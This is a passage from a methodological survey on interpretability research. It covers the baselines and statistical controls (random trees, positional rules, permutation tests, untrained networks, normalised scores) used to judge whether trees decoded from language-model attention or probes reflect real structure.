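Random trees can also be given too much information. Hoover and colleagues drew random trees with exactly the same link lengths as the reference, and these scored 0.37. Such trees are useful for testing whether a decoder recovers more than link lengths, but the decoder never received the reference lengths.

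### When the number of links can vary

Researchers who infer causal graphs from data face the same problem, complicated by the fact that their graphs can have any number of links. *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) proposes that they always report a random graph with as many links as the estimated one. This serves as a negative control, a comparison that cannot contain the effect under study.

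If an estimated graph has m links placed at random, the number of correct links follows the hypergeometric distribution, like the number of winning tickets among m drawn from a box without replacement. The expected precision is the density of the true graph, or the share of all possible links that it contains. The expected recall is the density of the estimated graph. For two trees over n items, both densities are 2/n, as in the first calculation above.

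Chance scores can be very high in dense graphs. In Petersen's example, the true graph has five nodes and eight of the ten possible links. Random graphs with seven links had a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75.

The expected F1 of a random graph rises with each link added. In the part of the Fiona proof used earlier, six of the ten possible pairs have a link. If direction is ignored, a graph with four random links has an expected F1 of 0.48, one with six has 0.6, and one that links every pair has 0.75. A decoder given only the order of the statements could link every pair in that order and also get 0.75 on directed links. Zhong and colleagues choose their thresholds to maximise F1, and the same tuning on random numbers would favour loose thresholds, so random graphs with strict thresholds would be too easy to beat.

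The same problem affects distances. On a well-known protein dataset, Petersen counted the link changes needed to turn the graphs produced by five algorithms into the accepted graph. The NOTEARS graph needed the fewest changes, 22, and the PC graph needed 23, but NOTEARS had proposed only 16 links and PC 24. Petersen then compared each graph with 1,000 random graphs that had the same number of links. Random graphs did at least as well as NOTEARS about 5% of the time and at least as well as PC about 0.1% of the time. An empty graph would have needed only 20 changes, fewer than any of the algorithms' graphs.

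For measures with no exact formula, Petersen simulates the control in four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on many simulated problems and record how many links it returns each time.
2. For each problem, draw a random graph whose number of links comes from those records. If the algorithm returns a special type of graph, convert the random graph to that type.
3. Score the random graph against the true one.
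4. Compare the two scores problem by problem. The p-value is the share of problems in which the algorithm does no better than the random graph.

Petersen applied this to PC on graphs with ten nodes. When the true graphs had 15 links, PC's precision averaged 0.90 and the controls' averaged 0.33. When they had 30 links, the averages were 0.85 for PC and 0.66 for the controls, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. PC's precision was therefore evidence of skill only on the sparser graphs, though it was almost as high on the denser ones.

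*Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which each random graph has exactly as many links as the estimated graph for that problem. Other papers use "random baseline" to mean different kinds of graph. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (2023) puts the nodes in a random order and keeps each possible link with probability 0.5, while *Score matching through the roof* (2024) gives the random graph the same link probability as the true one. If the true graph is a tree over ten items, the first kind of random graph averages 22.5 links and scores an undirected F1 of about 0.29, while the second averages nine links and scores about 0.20.

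### The best of 144 heads

The baselines so far assume a single random tree, but a researcher who decodes a tree from each of BERT's 144 attention heads and reports the best one has 144 chances to get a high score by luck.

Suppose each head makes every item pick a later item at random. One such head finds the whole reference tree of the running example with probability 1/120. The chance that at least one of 144 independent heads finds it is

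1 − (119/120)¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.70

At least one head will almost certainly score 0.8 or more. With top-down splitting, a random head produces the reference tree with probability 1/15, so at least one perfect match among 144 heads is practically guaranteed. Real heads are not independent, so 144 of them amount to fewer than 144 independent tries. But researchers often try several layers, decoders and thresholds too, and each combination is another try.

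Using more test problems reduces the effect, provided that the researcher picks one head for all of them. If every head guesses as above, each has a true accuracy of 0.46. The best of 144 heads will average about 0.61 on ten six-item problems, about 0.50 on 100 and about 0.47 on 1,000. If the researcher instead picks a different head for each problem, adding problems doesn't help, because the best head for each problem still finds the whole tree about 70% of the time.

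Picking the best head has the greatest effect on scores for rare kinds of link. For each grammatical relation, Htut and colleagues picked the best of 384 heads using the same sentences they reported scores on. They did the same for a BERT with random weights. Its best head for direct objects got 12.9% right, but its best head for clausal subjects got 22.2%, the highest of its 15 results. All the reported scores for clausal subjects are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the data contained only about 27 of them. With so few cases, one of 384 heads can easily do well by luck. The comparison between the trained and random models is still fair because both had the same number of tries, but the right-branching baseline had only one.

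The standard solution is to divide the problems into two sets. The researcher chooses the head, layer, decoder and thresholds on the first set and scores that choice on the second. A head that won by luck will fall back to its true accuracy on the new problems. When there are too few problems to split this way, cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher makes the choice on four fifths of the problems, scores it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every problem has been in the scored fifth once.

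Using test data for training or tuning doesn't always change the result much, but finding out requires rerunning the experiment with separate data. The original PRPN experiments used the test sentences, without their trees, for training, and some of the tuning used them too. When Htut and colleagues trained the parser with separate training, validation and test sets, its average F1 on the test sentences was 26.2, compared with 26.4 before.

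Without separate data, the random trees should get as many tries as the real ones. That means generating 144 sets of random numbers, decoding them all, and comparing the best random result with the best real one.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how well decoded trees would score if they matched the reference trees only by chance. It rearranges the data to destroy any real match, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of rearrangements that score at least as well as the original.

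One version shuffles the names of the nodes. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) uses it to check a proposed causal graph against data. Eulig and colleagues count the statistical independences that the graph implies but the data contradicts, and compare this count with the counts for copies of the graph with the node names shuffled. The copies have the same shape, so they imply the same number of independences, and a graph can't score well merely because it implies few. Six nodes can be rearranged in 720 ways and ten in more than three million, so they use a random sample.

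This test can overstate the evidence for a match when the order of the items matters. The decoded tree in the running example has three correct links out of five. Swapping the names of its items in every possible way gives 120 different trees, and only 5 of them have three or more correct links, so the p-value is 0.04. But the decoder could never produce most of those 120 trees, because they have a parent to the left of one of its children. Passing random numbers through the decoder instead gives a p-value of 0.53.

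For a whole test set, a better baseline keeps the decoded trees fixed and shuffles the reference trees among problems with the same number of inputs, so that each decoded tree is scored against another problem's reference tree. The shuffled scores include whatever the decoder gains from general biases, such as one towards short links or balanced trees. If the true pairing scores higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the decoder must be finding something specific to each problem. The test works only if the reference trees differ, because shuffling would change nothing if every problem had the shape of the running example.

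If the researcher chose the best head using the same problems the test uses, that choice has to be repeated for each shuffle. The test then compares the best of 144 real scores with the best of 144 shuffled scores.

### Intervals

A researcher can use the bootstrap to estimate how large the advantage over chance is and how precisely we know it, which a p-value doesn't show. The researcher draws 100 problems at random from a test set of 100, allowing repeats, and computes their average score. The researcher repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages form an interval for the true score.

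The draws should be whole problems rather than single links, because links within a tree tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a decoder scores 1 on 50 six-item problems and 0.2 on another 50, for an average of 0.6. Drawing whole problems gives an interval of about 0.52 to 0.68. Drawing from the 500 links as if they were independent gives 0.56 to 0.64, which is too narrow.

A comparison of a decoder with random trees should use a confidence interval for the difference between their scores on the same problems. Petersen warns against checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because this misses many real differences. Suppose the decoder scores 0.60 and the random trees score 0.53, each with a standard error of 0.02. Their intervals, 0.56 to 0.64 and 0.49 to 0.57, overlap slightly. But if the two errors are independent, the interval for the difference is about 0.01 to 0.13, which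 excludes zero.

Resampling the problems does not show how much scores vary between training runs. When Htut and colleagues trained one version of PRPN five times, its F1 on the full test set had a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

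## Baselines that know only position

Much of a reference tree can be predicted from the positions of the inputs alone, because many of its links typically join neighbours and, in some datasets, nearly all the trees branch in the same direction. If a decoded tree scores no better than a fixed rule based on these patterns, its score is no evidence that the model computed anything specific to the input.

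### The simplest trees

A right-branching tree splits off the first item at every step, as in (a(b(c(d(e f))))). A left-branching tree splits off the last item, as in (((((a b) c) d) e) f). An adjacent chain links every item to its neighbour. A fixed-offset rule picks the item a set number of places away as the parent, so with an offset of +2, c is the parent of a.

Some of these baselines become identical under the storage rule. If each result is stored at the last item of its span, the left-branching tree becomes the adjacent chain, and the right-branching tree becomes a star in which every other item attaches to f. If each result is stored at the first item instead, the right-branching tree becomes the chain and the left-branching tree becomes a star around a. The table uses the last-item rule, as before.

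| Tree scored on the running example | Attachment accuracy | Span F1 | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded tree | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Left-branching tree (adjacent chain) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Right-branching tree | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Fixed offset of +2 | 0.4 | – | – |

The left-branching tree ties the decoded tree on all three measures. A researcher who compared the decoded tree only with the right-branching tree could report twice the baseline's span F1, but that baseline scores below random trees, which average 0.31 or 0.40 depending on how we draw them.

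Left-branching does better because the reference tree leans slightly to the left. *Tree-shape Uncertainty for Analyzing the Inherent Branching Bias of Unsupervised Parsing Models* (Ishii and Miyao, 2023) adapts a measure of lean from evolutionary biology. The measure takes the number of leaves on the right minus the number on the left at each inner node of a two-way tree, adds up these differences, and divides by the largest possible total, which is 10 for six inputs. The score runs from −1 for a left-branching tree to 1 for a right-branching one. The reference tree scores −0.2 and the decoded tree 0.5, so this decoder erred towards the right.

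Papers use "right-branching" for different things. For span scores, it usually means the tree defined above. Clark and colleagues use it for the rule that a word's parent is always the next word to its right, which gives the left-branching tree under our storage rule. Linguists call English a right-branching language for the opposite reason to Clark and colleagues' rule, because the parent tends to come before the words that depend on it, as in "eat food". *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* calls the adjacent chain "adjacent-branching". A paper can avoid the confusion by printing its baseline tree for one short example.

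### Single attention heads and fixed offsets

Some attention heads do little more than attend to a fixed offset. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that on average put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five that put more than half on the next. A decoder applied to such a head will return something close to an adjacent chain, and it will get every link between neighbours right.

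To find out which heads do more than this, Clark and colleagues scored each one on English newspaper sentences with hand-made grammatical trees. The best head found the right parent for 34.5% of words, while always choosing the next word was right for 26.3%. That is a small margin, given that this head was the best of 144. The result is different when they compare the best head for each grammatical relation with the best offset for that relation.

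| Relation | Example | Best head | Best offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | "ball" in "throw the ball" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Determiner | "the" in "the ball" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb particle | "up" in "give up" | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun modifying a noun | "tennis" in "tennis ball" | 70.4% | 70.2% |

The head for direct objects is the most convincing of these, because it finds the verb even though the distance between a verb and its object varies. The 70.4% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that picks the next word does as well.

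Simple baselines can use matching words as well as position. Clark and colleagues also tested whether a head links a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same one. The best head was right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention and 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word. A variable name that appears twice in a calculation allows the same kind of shortcut, so a baseline that links matching names belongs beside the positional ones.

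In the experiment with 384 heads described earlier, Htut and colleagues also used the most common offset between parent and child as a baseline for each relation. The best head found 86.4% of direct objects, against 40.5% for the offset and 12.9% for the BERT with random weights. For adjectives such as "red" in "red ball", the three figures were 84.0%, 78.7% and 11.1%. Most of the score for adjectives could therefore come from position. The random network alone would not have revealed this difference between the relations, because the best head beat it by similar margins on both.

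### Whole trees and the adjacent chain

Htut and colleagues used a maximum spanning tree algorithm to decode whole trees from attention. Even when the algorithm was given the true root, the trees were at best slightly better than a right-branching baseline. They concluded that some BERT heads specialize in particular relations, but no head's attention forms a whole grammatical tree.

Hoover and colleagues reached a similar result with a different kind of link. They hid a word from a language model and recorded the probability the model gave it. Then they hid a second word as well and recorded the probability again. The link weight for words i and j is

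log [ p(wᵢ | all other words) / p(wᵢ | all other words except wⱼ) ]

which is large if seeing word j makes word i much easier to guess. They added the weights for the two directions and took the best tree without crossing links. On 1,700 newspaper sentences, the undirected accuracy was 0.46 for BERT base, while the adjacent chain scored 0.49. None of the other models they tried beat the chain either.

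That total does not show how results vary with link length. The chain finds every link between neighbours, about half (49%) of the links in the reference trees, and none of the longer ones.

| Links from | Overall | Neighbours: precision | Neighbours: recall | Longer links: precision | Longer links: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Adjacent chain | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 | – | 0 |
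| BERT base | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BERT large | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| XLNet base | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

BERT base scores lower than the chain overall, but 27% of its longer links are correct, compared with 8% for random numbers. So the model's predictions carry some information about grammar that the chain lacks. BERT large scores higher overall than XLNet, a language model trained to predict words in varying orders, but XLNet finds nearly twice as many of the longer links. BERT large gets much of its score from linking neighbouring words, as the chain does. Its precision and recall imply that about 72% of its links join neighbours (Hoover and colleagues report that figure for BERT base, but the base model's numbers imply about 62%).

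The effect of length can also be mistaken for something else. In Hoover and colleagues' results, accuracy seemed higher for grammatical relations whose links are short on average, but this pattern disappeared once they removed the links between neighbouring words.

The same breakdown separates the two trees that tie at 0.6 in the running example. Three reference links join neighbours (a-b, c-d and e-f) and two are longer (b-d and d-f). The chain contains all three neighbour links but neither longer link. The decoded tree contains two neighbour links and one longer link, d-f. Since random splitting also recovers a third of the longer links on average, one such link in one tree is very weak evidence. A recall of 0.5 on longer links over several hundred problems, against 0.33 for random splitting, would be much stronger evidence.

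In reasoning graphs, the length of a link can also be measured as the difference in depth between the two statements it connects. Zhong and colleagues grouped links by this length and found that short links become recoverable in earlier layers of the model, while links that span several levels become recoverable only in later layers. An average over all links would have hidden this pattern.

The strength of the adjacent chain varies with the language. *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* compared it with the best of 144 heads of multilingual BERT on the same 1,000 sentences in 18 languages. The head scored higher in every language, by 47% to 36% in English and 53% to 40% in Czech, but only by 45% to 43% in Japanese and 41% to 40% in French. Selecting the best head could by itself explain the small margins.

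The baseline also depends on how the data is prepared. For the same English collection, Hoover and colleagues report 42% for the adjacent chain and quote 40% from a third paper for what should be the same rule. They suggest that the difference comes from data processing. The range from 36% to 42% is wider than several of the margins above, so researchers should recompute the baseline with their own settings rather than copy it from another paper.

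### Branching trees in English and Japanese

Right-branching is the strongest position-only baseline for spans in English. On the standard newspaper test set, Kim and colleagues report a span F1 of 39.4 for right-branching trees, 18.5 for balanced ones, 18.1 for random ones and 8.7 for left-branching ones. When they decoded trees from eight language models by splitting at the largest gap, only XLNet base scored higher than right-branching, with 40.1, and one other model tied with right-branching.

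The two again differ by phrase type. Right-branching trees contain 71% of the verb phrases and 24% of the noun phrases, while XLNet base's trees contain 26% and 56%. Trees with nearly the same F1 can therefore recover quite different phrases, and a right-branching rule cannot explain the model's success on noun phrases.

A left-branching language such as Japanese changes which baseline is strong. Li, Cao and colleagues, whose comparison of parsers came up in connection with span F1, report these pooled scores on all test sentences without punctuation:

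| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Right-branching tree | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| Left-branching tree | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| URNNG | 35.9 | 0.7 |
| DIORA | 46.3 | 29.9 |

URNNG's English score is identical to that of the right-branching tree and did not vary across five training runs. Without that baseline, the score would look like moderate success. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the parser had mostly degenerated into right-branching, and its Japanese score supports this conclusion. DIORA beats both branching trees in both languages, which is much better evidence that it has learned something about sentences.

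Punctuation affects the baseline as strongly as it affected the parser CCM. When Li, Cao and colleagues left punctuation in place, the right-branching tree's score in English fell from 35.9 to 0.1, and moving the marks as before brought it back to 35.5. Attaching an equals sign at the top of the running example's reference tree lowers the right-branching tree's score from 0.25 to 0 and raises the left-branching tree's score from 0.5 to 0.6. The baseline should get the same clean-up as the decoded trees.

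### When the decoder supplies the shape

A decoded tree can also match a positional baseline because the decoding method itself favours trees of that shape. For example, Dyer and colleagues analysed a right-leaning variant of top-down splitting, which cuts the sentence just before the word with the highest score. If the scores are random, a group of words at the end of the sentence is twice as likely to form a span as an equally long group at the start. On six items, the decoder can return only 35 of the 42 binary trees. Dyer and colleagues also ran the mirror image of this decoder, which puts the highest-scoring word in the left-hand part. With the same ordinary language model, this change alone lowered F1 on the English test set by about 13 points, from 47.0 to 33.8.

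On the running example, the bias would work the other way because the reference leans left. Random scores average 0.36 with the right-leaning decoder and 0.41 with its mirror image. A bias of this size matters when the reported margin over a baseline is only a few points.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of a right-branching bias by raising the gap distances near the start of the sentence, so that the decoder tends to cut early. The increase falls steadily to zero at the last gap. This raised the models' F1 by up to ten points, mainly on verb phrases and subordinate clauses, although the added term contains no information about the sentence. The bias can lower F1 when the reference tree leans left. In the running example, the distances 0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.1 give the reference tree. With Kim and colleagues' setting, they become about 1.07, 1.55, 1.14, 1.22 and 0.10. The first cut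 then falls between b and c, the tree becomes ((a b)((c d)(e f))), and F1 drops from 1 to 0.75.

In *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested methods for an unintended bias toward left- or right-branching trees. They trained the same models on English and on English with the words of each sentence in reverse order, decoded trees from both, and subtracted one F1 from the other. A method without this bias should have a gap near zero. The right-branching baseline has a gap of 25.4 points. One published method scored 35.8 with BERT on English, the same as right-branching trees, but 19.5 on reversed English.

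They then replaced parts of the method with random numbers to find the source of the lean towards right-branching. With random distances, splitting at the largest gap produced almost no lean. With random attention weights, the lean depended on the mask. It was −0.05 when every word could attend to every other, but 7.3 points towards right-branching when words could attend only to earlier ones, as in GPT-2. This matters for computation trees because most models that researchers now study read from left to right.

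Perfectly even attention, which carries no information about content, gives opposite trees depending on the decoder. The rows of attention weights for a and b differ a lot because a has one item to attend to and b has two, while the rows for e and f are nearly the same. The summed absolute differences between neighbouring rows are 1, 0.67, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.33. Because these gaps shrink from left to right, the splitting decoder returns the right-branching tree. The reversed strongest-attention rule turns the same attention into the adjacent chain, which corresponds to the left-branching tree. A single branching baseline will therefore miss one of the two trees.

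Ishii and Miyao object that reversing a corpus may not reverse the information in it. Strings such as ab, abb and abbb can come from a grammar whose trees lean left or from one whose trees lean right, so neither the corpus nor its reverse has to favour a direction. They build a corpus that cannot favour either direction. They pair up the words of the vocabulary at random, reverse every sentence, replace each word with its partner, and add the results to the original corpus. Reversing every sentence of the enlarged corpus and swapping the paired words gives the same corpus. Any grammar that fits it with left-leaning trees therefore has an equally complex mirror image that fits it equally well with right-leaning trees.

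Ishii and Miyao trained three parsers on such texts, 15 times on each. DIORA's trees had an average lean near 0. PRPN always leaned right, as Dyer and colleagues' analysis predicts for its decoder. URNNG leaned almost completely to the right on texts made from short English sentences and to the left on those made from longer ones, so its lean seems to depend on factors such as sentence length and vocabulary size. Ishii and Miyao warn against subtracting the measured lean from a parser's score, because nobody knows how lean affects F1, or whether a parser leans the same way on ordinary text.

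### Position bias in left-to-right models

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain where positional patterns in attention come from by analysing a simplified transformer with only attention layers and a left-to-right mask. They prove that as layers are added, every token draws almost all of its content from the first token. This happens because later tokens draw on the first one both directly and through every token in between, and each layer adds more such routes. Many models also weaken attention to distant tokens, which works against this bias toward the first token.

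If all six items of the running example spread their attention evenly, then after just two layers f draws 41% of its content from a and only 3% from itself.

Large trained models do not collapse onto the first token in this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the discrepancy to the residual path, which carries each token's own hidden state past the attention and adds it back afterwards. They describe a layer as

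R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A holds the attention weights (adjusted, in some models, for what attention does with the content it collects), I leaves every token as it is, and λ is the relative strength of attention. The product of these matrices over all layers estimates how much each input token influences the last one. With λ = 0.5 and two layers of even attention, f draws the following shares from a to f: 0.19, 0.14, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.34. The first and last items now have the most influence and the middle has the least.

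Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated λ for each layer and compared the predictions with the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average discrepancy was 0.09, against 0.62 for a version without the residual path. Many profiles were U-shaped, as in the small example. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a model of unlimited depth collapses onto the first token only if the values of λ add up to infinity.

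Neither paper decodes trees, but their results imply that a method that ranks statements by their influence on the last token will tend to favour those at the start and end of the prompt, whatever they contain. If the useful facts are there, the method will appear to work well. The matching baseline selects as many statements as the method does, taking them from the two ends of the prompt.

### Positional baselines for computation trees

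Researchers studying reasoning trees have been slower to adopt these comparisons. Zhong and colleagues compare their probes with three alternatives: the statement without the problem, word counts in place of hidden states, and shuffled labels. None of these tests how well the order of the statements alone predicts the tree. A baseline that uses only this order can score well, because a written solution usually presents its steps in the order of the proof. In the part of the Fiona proof used earlier, a chain linking each statement to the next has an edge F1 of 0.8.

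Fixed offsets should come from training problems, with a separate offset for each kind of link. In the running example, links between inputs have an offset of +1 and links between results an offset of +2, so a rule with these two offsets gets all five links right. This score is generous because we fitted the rule to the same tree we scored it on and specified which kind of link each item needs. The rule is a fair baseline for heads that a researcher also picked separately for each kind of link, but not for a decoder that has to build the whole tree on its own.

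A still stronger baseline returns the most common tree among training problems with the same number of inputs. If every problem has the form ((a + b) × (c + d)) − (e + f), this baseline scores 1, and a decoder's score cannot show that it has learned anything from the model. The baseline is weaker when the problems are more varied. Researchers should run it together with the left-branching tree, the right-branching tree, the adjacent chain and the fitted offsets, and compare the decoder with whichever scores highest. All of these baselines take very little computation.

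An even better approach is to build the problems so that position is uninformative. For bracketed arithmetic, a researcher can do this by using every tree shape equally often. With six inputs, left- and right-branching trees then both average a span F1 of 0.29, and no fixed tree averages more than 0.31.

Varying the tree shapes does not weaken the adjacent chain much when links are scored. Under our storage rule, an item attaches to its right-hand neighbour whenever that neighbour forms the whole right part of a split. If all shapes of a two-way tree over n inputs are equally likely, this happens n/2 times on average, so the chain has an expected attachment accuracy of n/(2(n − 1)). That is 0.6 for six inputs and 0.53 for 20. Position alone can therefore explain an attachment accuracy of about 0.5 on bracketed arithmetic. Span F1 or the accuracy on longer links is more informative.

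The reversal test is easier to run on arithmetic. Li, Liu and colleagues had to train new language models on reversed English, but a sum or a product can be written the other way round. If we change the minus sign in the running example to a plus, the mirror image is (f + e) + ((d + c) × (b + a)). A left-branching tree scores 0.5 on the original and 0.25 on the mirror image, and a right-branching tree does the reverse. A decoder that follows the calculation should do about equally well on both. A large gap would suggest that the decoder or the model's attention is biased toward one branching direction.

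If the task allows it, shuffling also removes the advantage of neighbours. In the k-th smallest task of Hou and colleagues, the 16 numbers come in random order, so every position has a k/16 chance of holding a useful number and no positional rule can pick out the useful numbers better than chance. The facts and rules in a logic puzzle can also be shuffled, and so can the steps of a calculation if they are written as separate statements, such as "s = a + b" and "t = c + d". The adjacent chain then has an expected undirected accuracy of 2/n, the same as a random tree.

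Shuffled problems may be harder for the model, and it may solve them in a different way, so a researcher who wants to know how the model handles ordered problems still has to test those. In that case, it is best to use both sets. The positional baselines are run on the ordered set, and the shuffled set is used to check that the decoder can find links that cannot be inferred from position.

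## Untrained models and other controls

Unlike positional baselines, which never run the model, an untrained-model control runs the network with some or all of its learned weights replaced by random numbers. The researcher feeds in the same problems and applies the same decoder or probe. The random network still gives every token a vector, mixes information between tokens and, if it is a left-to-right model, masks later tokens. If its trees score as well as the trained model's, the architecture, the input and the probe can produce that score without any learning by the model.

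In the running example, suppose the splitting decoder works on rows of attention weights. Networks usually start with small weights, so before training the queries and keys are small and attention is nearly even. The decoder should then return the right-branching tree, as it does when attention is perfectly even. The tree decoded from the trained model beats the right-branching tree but only ties with the left-branching one, so the positional baselines are still needed alongside an untrained model.

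### How much of the model to randomise

Hou and colleagues used GPT-2 and LLaMA with all weights randomised. Clark and colleagues kept BERT's learned embeddings, the vectors that represent words and positions before the first layer, and randomised everything after them. This control tests whether information about single words is enough once random layers have mixed it. Hewitt and Manning added a single random layer on top of learned word vectors.

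The scale of the random weights matters too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several random versions of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version used Pythia's saved weights from before training. Two others redrew the weight matrices, with or without the embeddings, from normal distributions with the mean and variance of each trained matrix. The redrawn networks gave results closer to the trained model's than the saved initial weights did, and Heap and colleagues suspect that weight scale is the reason. Larger weights also tend to make attention less even, so a freshly initialised model should produce the right-branching tree above, but a redrawn one may not.

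*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists narrower controls, such as randomising one block of layers, using a checkpoint from partway through training, or applying a random rotation to the hidden states. The rotation would be useless for some tree decoders because it leaves every distance between hidden states unchanged. A decoder that splits at the largest distance, for example, would return the same tree.

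### Hidden states from a random layer

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe multiplies hidden states by a learned matrix B and predicts the distance between words i and j as ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖². Because the probe learns B from reference trees, it might learn to parse from any informative input. To check this, Hewitt and Manning chose baselines that contain information useful to a parser but can't parse on their own. One baseline uses a random recurrent layer, which reads the words one by one in both directions and carries a running summary. The layer is the same size as those in ELMo, a recurrent language model.

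| Source of the tree | Correct links | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Word order alone (adjacent chain) | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| Averages of word vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Word vectors after one random recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The random layer scores 10.9 points higher than the word-order baseline, even though it has learned nothing about how words combine. Each of its hidden states still contains some information about the surrounding words and their order, which the probe learns to use. Hewitt and Manning found that the resulting trees were mostly chains with simple deviations.

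BERT-large scores 55.7 points above the word vectors but only 22.7 above the random layer. Using only the first comparison would more than double the improvement attributed to the model's handling of context. The gap over the random layer is even smaller in rank correlations, where the depth correlation was 0.75 with the random layer and 0.88 with BERT-large.

The random layer is a better control for ELMo than for BERT, which is a transformer. Hewitt and Manning did not report results for an untrained transformer, so we don't know how much of BERT's 82.5% could come from its architecture alone.

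### Trained probes on random attention

Clark and colleagues' larger probe combines the attention weights of all 144 heads with GloVe vectors, fixed word vectors learned from how often words occur near each other. For each pair of words, the probe uses their vectors to compute a weight for every head. It can therefore give more weight to the head for determiners when the words are "the" and "cat", and to other heads for other pairs.

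| Input to the probe | Correct parents |
|---|---|
| None (the next word is always the parent) | 26% |
| Random attention and word vectors | 30% |
| Word vectors and distance between the words | 58% |
| BERT's attention alone | 61% |
| BERT's attention and word vectors | 77% |

The untrained model is a weak baseline here, probably because random attention is nearly even. If all attention weights are equal, the probe's score for a pair of words splits into one part that depends on the candidate parent and another that depends on the child. The child's part is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out. The probe can then learn only that some words, such as verbs, are often parents, regardless of the child.

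Hidden states carry their input forward even through random layers, so an untrained model is likely to be a harder baseline to beat for probes of hidden states than for decoders that use attention.

The probe with real attention and word vectors beats the one with random attention by 47 points, but it beats the small network with word vectors and distances by only 19. The second figure is the better estimate of what BERT's attention adds, because a random BERT makes poor use of information available in the sentence. The 61% for attention alone is harder to judge, because Clark and colleagues did not report a score for random attention without word vectors, and the network that reached 58% had word vectors, which this probe lacked.

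### The normalised score

A raw score of 0.8 means little if the baseline is 0.75 and a lot if it is 0.3. Hou and colleagues therefore report how much of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score the model covers:

normalised score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A score equal to the baseline becomes 0, a perfect score stays at 1, and a score below the baseline becomes negative. In the running example, the decoded tree's span F1 of 0.5 becomes 0.33 against the right-branching tree, 0.17 against random splitting and 0 against the left-branching tree. Readers therefore cannot interpret a normalised score unless the paper names the baseline.

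MechanisticProbe has two steps, selecting the useful statements and assigning them heights, and Hou and colleagues use the untrained model as the baseline for both. The underlying measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. All scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

For heights in the k-th smallest task with k = 2, the untrained GPT-2 scored 73.18, the pretrained one 78.72 and the fine-tuned one 99.47. The normalised pretrained score is (78.72 − 73.18)/(100 − 73.18), which Hou and colleagues report as 20.65. The normalised fine-tuned score is 98.05. The table gives the raw height scores for every k and the normalised scores recomputed from them.

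| k | Untrained | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Pretrained, normalised | Fine-tuned, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.18 | 78.72 | 99.47 | 20.7 | 98.0 |
| 3 | 61.45 | 66.69 | 98.36 | 13.6 | 95.7 |
| 4 | 55.71 | 59.28 | 96.69 | 8.1 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 54.86 | 55.48 | 94.66 | 1.4 | 88.2 |
| 6 | 50.44 | 55.98 | 97.55 | 11.2 | 95.1 |
| 7 | 51.75 | 51.11 | 97.55 | −1.3 | 94.9 |
| 8 | 50.54 | 51.07 | 97.00 | 1.1 | 93.9 |

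(Two of the published values don't match the raw scores. For k = 5, the paper has 13.81 for the pretrained model, and for k = 7 it has 91.56 for the fine-tuned one.)

The untrained score for k = 2 is surprisingly high, since there are two useful numbers, one for each height, and guessing would score about 50. This may be because even an untrained GPT-2 gives each number its own fixed vector. The attention a number receives could then indicate which number it is, and a very small number is more likely to be the smallest in the list. We can detect this leak by testing an untrained model, but not by calculating the score for random guessing.

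For selecting the useful numbers, the pretrained model's normalised scores range from 5.9 to 25.9 and the fine-tuned model's from 76.6 to 93.7. The untrained model scores near 50. Its score of 48.38 for k = 1 is almost exactly that of a classifier that labels every number useless.

### How a high baseline magnifies noise

The formula divides every difference by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. One raw point becomes two normalised points with a baseline of 50 and 3.7 with the k = 2 baseline of 73.18. It would become ten with a baseline of 90.

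The baseline is also noisy, since a different set of random weights would give a slightly different score. If the untrained model had scored 74.18 instead of 73.18, the pretrained model's normalised score would fall from 20.7 to 17.6, while the fine-tuned model's would fall only from 98.0 to 97.9. This noise therefore doesn't undermine the conclusion that fine-tuned GPT-2's attention reveals the tree, but it does make the pretrained model's small scores unreliable. The pretrained model scores 0.62 raw points above the untrained model for k = 5 and 0.64 below it for k = 7, and either difference could be chance.

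Hou and colleagues repeated their experiments with other random seeds and found roughly the same results, but they report only one untrained score per task. Running several untrained networks and giving the range would be better. Researchers should also report the raw scores, as Hou and colleagues do in an appendix, because readers need them to check the normalisation.

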